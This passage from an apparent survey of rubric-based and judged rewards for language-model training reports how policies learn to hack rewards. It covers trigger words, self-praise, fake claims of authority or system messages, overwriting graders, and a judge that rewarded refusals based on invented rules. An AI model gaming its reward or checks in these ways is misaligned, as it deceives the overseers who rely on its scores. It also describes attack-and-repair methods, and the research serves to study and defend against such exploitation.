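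Suppose someone asks for an announcement of a bakery's new opening hours that has fewer than 120 words and includes the word "Sunday". A 150-word response that includes "Sunday" passes one of the two checks. If it scores 0.7 on the rubric and 8 out of 10 overall, its reward is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, or 0.67, at the start of training and 0.60 at the end. A response within the limit with the same rubric and overall scores would earn 0.83 at the start and 0.85 at the end. The penalty for breaking the limit therefore grows from 0.17 to 0.25, although a high enough rubric score could still make up for it.

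Weng and colleagues tested the contribution of each score by training a 7-billion-parameter model with the same prompts, settings and computing budget each time.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench (instructions) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

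Adding the code score improved instruction following without lowering the writing score, which GPT-4.1 assigned. Compared with the losses in *QUBRIC*, this result suggests that executable constraints do less harm when other scores cover the prose. But the two papers used different models and data, so the difference may have other causes.

The code also made the judged reward steadier. Weng and colleagues repeated the scoring ten times on 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each. Adding the code score reduced the share of advantages that changed sign between repetitions from 18.6% to 11.8%. It also raised the share of cases in which the highest-scoring response met every checkable requirement from 48.0% to 69.5%.

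These comparisons depend on the generated programs being correct. Weng and colleagues ran each program once to confirm that it worked, but a program that counts words incorrectly would pass that test. Counting words is much simpler than testing a software repair, so the error rate is probably far below the 61.9% that Rajan found.

### Checking individual criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from Huawei, uses programs inside the rubric. For a criterion with a definite answer, a language model copies the relevant value from the response, and a program compares that value with the correct one. For the bakery page, the model might copy out the Sunday opening hours. The model isn't given the correct hours, so it can't supply them when the page leaves them out.

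*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also requires that any value a program checks appear in the response itself. This rules out having a model decide whether the layout is clear and a program then confirm that the model answered "yes", because a judge would still be making the decision even though the final comparison is exact.

A response gets zero reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so optional details can't make up for a serious fault. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero.

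The gate can be harsher than it first appears because the method stretches each criterion's scores within a group before applying it. If every response scores above a threshold on a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Under the published formulas, a response that is slightly worse than the others on two essential criteria counts as only partly meeting both and loses its whole reward, even if all the responses were good.

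The paper compares this reward with ordinary verifiable rewards on three sets of questions about images, using the same 30-billion-parameter model. With this reward, average scores on 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. Each figure comes from the run's best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. The gains show that scoring details and intermediate steps can help a model answer correctly. Because the benchmarks grade answers, they don't measure whether the model's explanations became clearer.

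### Writing better rubrics before training

A vague request limits how precise a rubric can be. "Make a good website for my bakery" gives a judge little to check. If the request also says that customers collect orders from the side door after eight o'clock, the judge can check whether the website tells them so. *QUBRIC* has several strong models answer each open-ended prompt, then extracts the main points of their answers. It then rewrites the prompt as a specific scenario in which one or two of those points are the right answer, and writes criteria from the differences between a strong model's response and the policy's.

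Zhang and colleagues want each criterion to contain the knowledge needed to apply it. A judge can check "the page says that customers collect from the side door after eight" against the page alone, but to check "the page gives accurate collection details" it also needs the correct details. In their comparison, rubrics for the original prompts lowered the score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts from 71.0 to 68.6, and the full method raised it to 76.5. The rewriting makes training requests easier to grade, but the model must also handle the vague requests that users will still send.

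Other methods look for gaps in a finished rubric. RubricArmor, from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), searches for exploits before the policy can find them. An attacker model writes a response that should earn full marks despite a serious defect. For the bakery rubric, this could be a page with five screens of accurate, relevant text above the order button. If the usual judge gives the page full marks and a separate judge agrees that the defect is serious, another model revises the rubric, perhaps by requiring the button to appear on the first screen. The method keeps the revision only if the page now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the other criteria are still sound.

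The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses from nine evaluation sets by checking how often the better response scored higher.

| How a model produced the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly from the prompt | 70.11% |
| Looking for defects without writing responses | 71.69% |
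| Writing responses without trying to exploit the rubric | 72.80% |
| The best competing method | 73.97% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.09% |

Neither part of the attack did nearly as well alone, so the benefit seems to come from writing complete responses that exploit the rubric. When Yang and colleagues used the rubrics for reinforcement learning, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings. The method can repair only the faults that its attacker finds and its quality judge detects, so a fault that language models tend to overlook would remain in the rubric.

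### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric that is adequate at the start of training may become inadequate as the policy changes. Online Rubrics Elicitation and DR Tulu, two methods from 2025, therefore revise the criteria during training. Online Rubrics Elicitation derives new criteria by comparing pairs of responses. If the policy has started adding long histories of bread to bakery pages, comparing a recent page with an earlier one can reveal the change, and a new criterion can penalise it.

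Yang and colleagues object that methods that refine rubrics using existing responses don't actively look for exploits. This matters less during training, when the responses include whatever exploits the policy has already learned. But a new criterion is added only after the policy has begun to learn the exploit, and only if the model comparing the responses regards it as a fault. Weng and colleagues prefer to fix the criteria in advance so that every response to a prompt is judged by the same standard. GRPO needs this consistency only within each group of responses, so a developer can revise the rubric between updates without making the advantages meaningless.

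*Rubric Dropout* varies which criteria count without writing new ones. For each prompt, it leaves a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward, keeping at least three, and draws a new selection at every step. All responses in a group are scored on the same criteria. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

The paper repeated its 8-billion-parameter runs with hidden criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 again graded the answers against complete rubrics.

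| Criteria hidden at each step | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria raised the late averages, which cover updates 400 to 600, by one to seven points but changed the best scores much less, so the method mainly slowed the decline. Even with half the criteria hidden, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In medicine, the full-rubric run's peak score was higher than the late average of either run with hidden criteria. Stopping at that peak would therefore have produced a better model, but a developer would have needed a trustworthy judge to know when to stop.

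Sometimes hiding a criterion makes it a less reliable target, especially for a response whose advantage depends on that criterion alone. But every criterion still influences training over many steps, and a quality missing from the rubric gets no reward.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the effect. If three criteria reward tidy headings and each is hidden independently half the time, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. The paper's block version hides similar criteria together, which raises this figure to 50%, and it improved the late scores further.

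### Why faults are hard to list

Faults are harder to list than desired content, which helps explain why presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. *Rubric Dropout* describes one response, a method called RIFL that adds the same list of negative criteria for known faults to every rubric, though someone has to write that list. However, Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged, so listing faults doesn't always help.

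Criteria about faults also can't be used alone, because an empty answer avoids most of them. A blank page meets the bakery rubric's requirement that no text cover other text, and it contains no unrelated sections. After dividing by the rubric's 10 positive points, the blank page scores 0.4, while the earlier page with clean text, the right opening hours and one unrelated section scores 0.3. A composite reward helps here because a blank page fails every button test.

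A program can generate some of the faults that a person would otherwise have to list. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them by adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting off the end or deleting values, then ran the 780 corrupted versions through the tasks' own graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full credit when the locations the task asked for were missing. None of the models Rajan used to attack the graders had exploited these five.

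The same approach could test a rubric for web pages by covering some text or removing the Sunday hours and seeing whether the score falls. It works for any fault that a program can introduce, but nobody knows how to write a program that makes a page slightly dull, so the approach can't yet test whether a rubric detects dullness.

### Every criterion is another proxy

Output can pass a new check without having the quality the check stands for. A rule that every function must have a comment rewards empty comments, and a limit on words per sentence rewards choppy prose. Gupta and Joshi describe logic problems that models should solve by working out a general rule, but the checker compared only the predicted labels. After training, one model listed the labels, without finding a rule, on up to 74% of the hard problems. A structural check designed to expose this shortcut kept the reward close to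 true performance.

Adding criteria also dilutes the existing ones. The requirement that no text cover other text is worth 4 of the bakery rubric's 10 positive points. Adding ten minor rules worth one point each would reduce its share to 4 of 20, and a policy could make up for overlapping text by meeting four of the minor rules. Gates for essential criteria prevent this trade, but someone has to decide which criteria are essential.

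Adding scores can still help, since in Weng and colleagues' experiment each addition improved all three tests. Kleinberg and Raghavan's analysis suggests that a new score helps when raising it through genuine work takes less effort than faking it, particularly if the same work also raises other scores. A check of the opening hours meets this condition because writing the correct hours is the easiest way to pass, but a count of comments doesn't, because an empty comment takes less effort than a useful one.

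### Adapting to each patch

A longer list of criteria may never be enough if the policy finds a new loophole each time one is closed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied this process in 72 simulated sets of regulations. A model proposed strategies, a simulator scored their outcomes, and reinforcement learning trained the model to propose strategies that scored higher. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it to a list given to the model. Strategies that broke a rule on the list earned no reward.

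In the 32 cases based on real regulations, the strategies matched 61% of the loopholes that the authorities later closed. A model given a growing list of rules in the same way, but without further training, matched 43%. The patches often closed only shallow exploits, and Liu and colleagues report that the contest never settled, because each new rule redirected the search towards subtler loopholes.

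The setup encouraged this outcome because the model could read every rule and earned extra reward for beating the best score so far. The result is therefore a warning about sustained search under changing rules. A policy in ordinary rubric training usually sees only the prompt, and it may adapt more slowly.

Repairing judges and tests can be worth the effort, even though it leaves some exploits open. In work that Gupta and Joshi summarise, retraining a judge on short strings that had fooled it cut the average number of false approvals during a training run from 655 to 42. A new search then found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Rajan cites a study in which repeated attack and repair cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 had spent 404 hours repairing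 or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacker still got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

A reduction of this size may be enough, since a policy has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. In Zhang's runs, the weak tests accepted many wrong programs, yet the policy didn't come to rely on such programs. Patching is most valuable against exploits the policy already produces often and becomes less urgent as the remaining ones become rarer.

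### Which qualities can become checks

Most qualities are partly checkable.

| Quality | What a program can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Code style | Formatting and type labels | Whether the structure helps a reader |
| Documentation | Whether each function has a comment | Whether the comment is useful |
| Security | Lapses that someone has already identified | Weaknesses in an unfamiliar design |
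| Layout | Overlapping text and poor contrast | Whether the page suits a bakery |
| Length | The number of words | Whether each passage is needed |
| Factual accuracy | Values with a known answer | Claims without a reference |

For the middle column, most of the effort goes into writing the programs and confirming that they accept good outputs. The programs give the policy a fixed target, and persuasive wording can't change their results, though the policy may still meet the letter of a rule and miss its purpose. The right-hand column needs a judge or a reward model, preferably one that scores specific criteria and whose score can't make up for a failed essential check.

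Neither the checks nor the rubric covers some qualities, because nobody has thought to ask for them. A bakery owner would have no reason to write a rule against putting five screens of text above the order button until someone had seen such a page. RubricArmor's attacker might propose one, or a comparison of old and new responses might reveal it during training. Until then, the policy keeps the missing quality only if that quality tends to accompany something the reward measures, or if the policy stays close to a model that already had it.

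## Which judge errors a model learns to exploit

Patching works best on exploits that a policy already produces often, so a developer needs to know which of a judge's errors will matter in training. Supporters of judged rewards expect wrong verdicts to average out over thousands of responses, while sceptics expect training to amplify them. Experiments support both views, largely because different experiments involve different kinds of error.

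An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is good or bad. It is systematic if its probability depends on some other feature of the response, such as its format or a particular word, which a policy can learn to produce or avoid. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

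### How much signal random errors leave

The earlier gap in average reward between good and bad responses, h − f, depends on two error rates. The false-positive rate, f, is the probability that a judge credits a bad response, and the false-negative rate, 1 − h, is the probability that it refuses credit to a good one. Substituting these gives

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

For the judge in the earlier example, which credited 20% of pages with overlapping text and rejected 5% of clean ones, J is 0.75.

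GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ. If half the pages are clean, this gap is 2.0 with a perfect judge and 1.5 with the flawed judge above. In large groups where 99% are clean, it is about 10 with a perfect judge and 3.2 with the flawed one. Random errors therefore slow the end of training more than the beginning.

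In the idealised model that Rad and colleagues analyse, bad responses eventually disappear as long as J is positive. Noise in the judge then affects only how quickly they disappear, which the researchers summarise as "rate, not fate". They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and flipping some of the test results. The Qwen model improved when J was above zero and got worse when it was below.

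Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the models in that experiment ended with scores of 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 without errors. Other models have tolerated more errors. One Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions (a J of 0.2), compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of the questions, which the formula does not predict.

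A developer who knows both error rates can correct the rewards so that they are right on average. For the judge above, subtracting 0.20 from each reward and dividing by 0.75 turns a reward of 1 into 1.07 and a reward of 0 into −0.27. Clean pages then average exactly 1 and faulty pages exactly 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two corrections based on such rates, both of which improved training with artificial and real errors. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. It also assumes that the error rates are the same for every kind of response, so it doesn't help once the policy favours the responses that the judge misjudges.

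### The case for a cheap judge

The strongest evidence that training can tolerate errors from real judges comes from Plesner and colleagues, whose policies learned almost as much from the cheap Gemma 4 26B as from the best judge tested. They screened 52 models as judges and trained with 12 of them, using more than 11,000 H100 GPU-hours. Averaged over medical, legal and financial tasks, policies trained with Gemma scored one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Gemma's grading cost 98.8% less than that of the frontier models that evaluated the results. An even cheaper judge saved 99.7% but lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on one set of medical tasks.

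The researchers also used F1 to measure how well each judge agreed with the frontier models before training. F1 combines the share of the judge's credits that are deserved with the share of deserved credits that the judge gives, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table shows four judges used to train the 8-billion-parameter policy, with results on the hard medical tasks.

| Training judge | F1 | Policy after training |
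|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B (the policy's own original version) | 0.76 | below the untrained policy |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | low, but above the untrained policy |

Two judges with the same agreement produced one of the best policies and one of the worst. Random errors should have led to similar results, which suggests that the number of errors is a poor guide to their effect. F1 doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, which might account for some of the difference.

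Plesner and colleagues did not study which errors caused which outcomes. They measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, whereas the policy's answers change during training, and they warn that the frontier models may share biases with the training judges. Two people checked 50 verdicts by one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, and found no mistakes, but a sample of 50 could contain none even if the true error rate were 4 or 5%. They also did not train a policy with a frontier model as the judge, so we can't tell from the study how much better such an expensive judge would have been.

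### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time to its verdicts and still measure how often the models were right. With no errors added, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% during training.

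| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes in either direction | rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | falls to nearly zero |

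Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. Even rejecting every correct answer written in English only delayed learning temporarily. The Qwen model started answering in Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

False positives were worse. Once approximate answers earned full reward, the policy could gain nothing by being more accurate, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. The two trigger words had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly still did the arithmetic, while a policy rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared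 with 85.6% under the correct checker.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association by the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger get under a correct checker. Suppose a policy writes two right answers, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1. If the trigger appears in both wrong answers and one right one, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33. If it appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.33.

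When the experiment was repeated with many three-token phrases as triggers, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them, because the correct part of the reward discouraged them. Rare phrases with a positive one could still spread along with the right answers.

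Another comparison shows that a checker with a lower error rate before training can still produce worse models. One flawed checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true value. Another accepted only those on one side, so it made fewer errors at first, but it trained worse models, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The researchers then replaced the flawed checker with the correct one on some training steps. Doing so once every ten steps overcame most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required the correct checker on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Similarly, a sound check in a composite reward may protect the work without removing the phrases that the judge rewards.

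All these errors were artificial, and the only task was one kind of arithmetic. Natural errors can be less harmful. In Zhang's experiment, weak coding tests accepted many wrong programs, but the policy did not learn to write more of them. Gupta and Joshi explain most of the conflicting results in their survey by whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the pattern is less well established for other models.

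Developers usually can't tell from the rewards alone which judge errors a model is learning to exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the data normally recorded during training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that a checker accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. Their correction, which uses separate audits of whether responses are right, makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely if it is strong enough to outweigh the reward for the errors.

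### Biases that accompany good work

*CHERRL*, the training environment that Wang and colleagues built, brings the same kind of controlled error to rubric judges. One model scores a response against its rubric. A second model looks for a chosen feature and returns 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The training reward is

rubric score + 0.5 × feature found

The four features were particular words, a special format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately with each feature on two prompt sets, one for instruction following and one for medical advice. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had visibly raised the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. Because that step depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

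The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This ratio is the odds that a successful response contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
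|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Special format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each collection, the policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature accompanied good work more often, probably because training spreads such a feature along with the good work before the bonus has much effect. With three biases per collection, both orderings would match by chance once in 36 times, so the evidence is only suggestive. The policy never exploited the bias toward blessings in the instruction tasks or the one toward the special format in the medical tasks, probably because it rarely produced those features.

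How fast a habit spread after its discovery seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B included the particular words every time but produced the special format only 66% of the time, and the format spread much more slowly than the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed the speed of the spread, but made it start earlier.

Self-praise did the most damage, even though the policy began learning it late. On HealthBench, the policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained policy and 47.4 for a policy trained without an added bias. The policies that learned particular words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, respectively. A short test run could therefore have missed the most harmful of these biases. However, a fixed bonus for one feature is simpler and probably larger than most biases in a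 real judge, and the rubric score used to measure true quality also came from a model.

### How often the policy meets the error

An error can affect training only if the policy writes a response that triggers it and the judge then gives credit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts

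One study trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a judge to compare each final answer with the known one. A hidden program also checked the answers but did not affect the reward. The study examined 14 known ways to fool such judges without solving the problem, including bare symbols, unsupported claims of correctness and text imitating a system message.

The policy almost never produced these patterns on its own. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning to teach the policy the patterns before reinforcement learning. In the main runs, each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and together they made up about a quarter.

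A later run with only two patterns shows how the calculation works. Each training step used 256 responses.

| | Claim of authority | Claim that a proof exists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's responses | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Share that the judge accepted | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The first pattern would earn undeserved reward more than twice as often as the second, although the second would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone. The policy exploited the first one first, at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a range of 44 to 153, based on the earlier runs.

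In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy always exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern in six of these runs, and the rate at which the policy produced each pattern did so in two. Exposure also predicted the first pattern in all six runs with two patterns each. Exposure had a smaller advantage in predicting whether the policy would exploit a given pattern at all, scoring 0.974 against 0.937 for the acceptance rate, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

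Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, each winning pattern had earned reward a few hundred times before then, so halving the exposure roughly doubled the wait. Extending the fitted line to the natural exposure of less than 0.03 gives a wait of more than 10,000 steps. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it suggests why many known flaws in judges never cause trouble in short runs.

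The measure covers only the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later learned another pattern that the judge accepted more readily. When a program rejected the winning pattern, the policy exploited a different one after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another.

These results come from one small policy, 300 training steps and patterns that the researchers planted. Developers can calculate exposure only for patterns they already know about. The idea still helps explain the ordinary leniency that Mahmoud and colleagues found in rubric judges. Suppose 30% of a policy's responses almost meet a criterion and the judge wrongly credits a tenth of those. The exposure is 256 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 7.7, more than twice that of the claim of authority. A minor judge error could therefore matter more than a glaring one if the policy produces the text that triggers it far more often.

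### Why hard problems invite exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained policies separately on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time, and easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. In 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems.

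Hard and easy problems differed in how many other responses were rewarded. Early in the runs with vulnerable judges, the judges accepted about 21% of all responses to hard problems and 64% of those to easy ones, so an accepted response received an advantage of about 1.8 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. This is a milder form of the earlier case, in which the only rewarded response in a group of eight had an advantage of √7.

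A pattern also spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response. If q is the average acceptance rate and a is the rate for the pattern, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an average advantage of +0.98 when q is 21%, and −0.06 when q is 64%. On the easy problems, honest attempts earned more reward than the pattern did. The direction of the result matches this arithmetic, but the two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so something other than difficulty might have contributed.

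### Stronger judges and several judges

A stronger judge reduces exposure to exploitation if it rejects the patterns the policy actually produces. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose under the weak judge but not under the strong one. A judge's general accuracy is less informative. One judge used by Lyu and colleagues was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers but was exploited in all three hard runs, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. Larger judges weren't always safer either. A judge with 35 billion parameters accepted a bare symbol as the answer to 85% of problems, whereas one with half a billion, trained specifically to compare answers, hardly ever accepted any of the patterns.

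Using several judges helps most if they make different mistakes. If three judges each credit a faulty page 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will credit it only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges shared so many errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

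*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of two judges as a training reward. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base with prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Before this training, the model scored 25.7% on HealthBench. Training with a single judge raised the score to between 29.6% and 33.9%, depending on which of five models was the judge.

Averaging two judges' ratings gave 30.7%, between their separate results of 29.6% and 33.8%. With averaging, a response that fools only one judge still gets half the credit. Liu and colleagues raised the score to 34.7% by ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. Each ignored response gets the average reward of its group, so its advantage is zero.

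Their full method also gives less weight to a judge that spreads its probability across the ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4 and another splits it evenly between 1 and 5, averaging 3. The second judge's rating has a variance of 4, so its weight is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the combined rating is 3.8 instead of 3.5. Together with the rule for disagreements, this weighting gave the best HealthBench score, 36.4%. On its own it gave only 33.0%, so removing disputed responses seems to have been essential.

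GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and was also one of the two judges in the best combination, which may have raised that combination's score. A test on difficult science questions with fixed answers avoids this problem. The gain there was much smaller, with the combination scoring 41.2% against 40.6% for the best single judge.

The rule for disagreements can't catch a mistake that both judges make, and many judges share a preference for long answers. In a test on 1,000 prompts, only 4% of the untrained policy's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, 16% to 97% did. The highest figure came from GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong judge. With GPT-4o-mini, a simple length penalty reduced the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score from 29.6% to 31.4%, perhaps partly because fewer answers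 were cut off. When a program can measure a bias, adding a check may therefore be cheaper and more reliable than adding another judge.

### What this implies for composite rewards

None of these experiments varied how often a policy passes a check while a judge scores a different quality, so the following conclusions about composite rewards are inferences from the judge-only results and the arithmetic of GRPO.

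A judged score is probably riskiest on prompts where the policy seldom earns the checked reward. Suppose a trick makes a bakery page look impressive but always breaks the order button. The layout judge credits the trick 80% of the time and ordinary pages 30% of the time. If the judge and the button tests each get half the weight, pages with the trick average 0.40, while ordinary pages average 0.15 plus half their probability of passing the tests. The trick therefore scores higher whenever ordinary pages pass less than half the time. Reducing the judge's weight to a tenth lowers that threshold to about 6%.

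The threshold may understate the risk at low weights, because GRPO enlarges the judge's influence in groups where nothing passes. Similarly, in a coding study described by Gupta and Joshi, policies that could overwrite the program evaluating them returned to this form of cheating most readily when honest reward was scarce.

Layout is a poor indicator of whether the buttons work. For qualities like this, a developer could withhold the judge's score on prompts with low pass rates, or train on the checks alone until the pass rate rises.

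Neither measure would stop a trick that leaves the button working, such as adding a paragraph of self-praise. The risk that the policy learns this trick depends on how often it already praises its own work, and a high pass rate does not reduce that risk.

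## How to tell whether an unscored quality was kept

A developer who knows that a page's order button works still has to find out whether training preserved the page's other qualities. Supporters of judged rewards often cite higher scores from another model as evidence that it did. Sceptics reply that those scores would also rise if the policy had only learned to produce what such models score highly.

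### Why a higher score can't settle it

A result can decide between two views only if they imply different outcomes. The training reward should rise under either view, because the algorithm is designed to raise it, so a rise doesn't support one view over the other.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a misleading rise in the score of a system that reviews contracts and other documents. One language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. Like training, this process optimizes against the judge, though it changes a prompt instead of a model's parameters. One new version told the reviewing model to open every explanation with a stock preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the model found defects no more precisely than before.

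Testing on new requests can expose answers that the policy has memorised, but the judge still gives credit for the same phrases it rewarded during training. Rephrasing the responses before scoring them reveals more. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a policy trained on a model that scores reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses. That share of the gain probably came from wording, though rephrasing can also introduce mistakes.

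A win under a different judge is better evidence, but only if the two judges make different mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge also rewarded refusals based on invented rules, so its rising score was misleading.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judges from other model families, using the training rubric | Several strong models grade every answer | Mistakes the judges share, and anything the rubric omits |
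| Judges without the rubric | About the same | Mistakes they share, and faults their instructions play down |
| Blind human raters | Many hours of skilled work | Faults that take testing or expertise to find |
| Qualities held out of every reward | Choosing and measuring them | Losses in qualities that nobody chose |

Model judges are cheap enough to use throughout training. Plesner and colleagues' price estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 puts the cost of grading 300 medical answers at about $40. At that price, it would cost about $2,300 for three judges to each grade 300 answers from each of 19 checkpoints.

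When Mahmoud and colleagues ran their panel without the rubric, the judges scored each pair of answers twice, once in each order, so that a preference for whichever answer came first would cancel out. Swapping the order would not correct for a preference that all the judges share for one kind of answer.

### Judges that share their mistakes

The finding that nine frontier judges carry about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges came from seven model families, and their main task was not to rate responses. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of sentences, 100 people had already given their answers, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The number of effective votes is

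k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between their errors. φ is 0 if their errors are independent, so every vote counts fully, and 1 if they always err together, so the whole panel counts as one vote. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which means a panel of nine counts as 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, a panel of three counts as 1.68 votes, and a panel of any size counts as at most about 2.6.

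On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, with the same individual error rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, and all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair.

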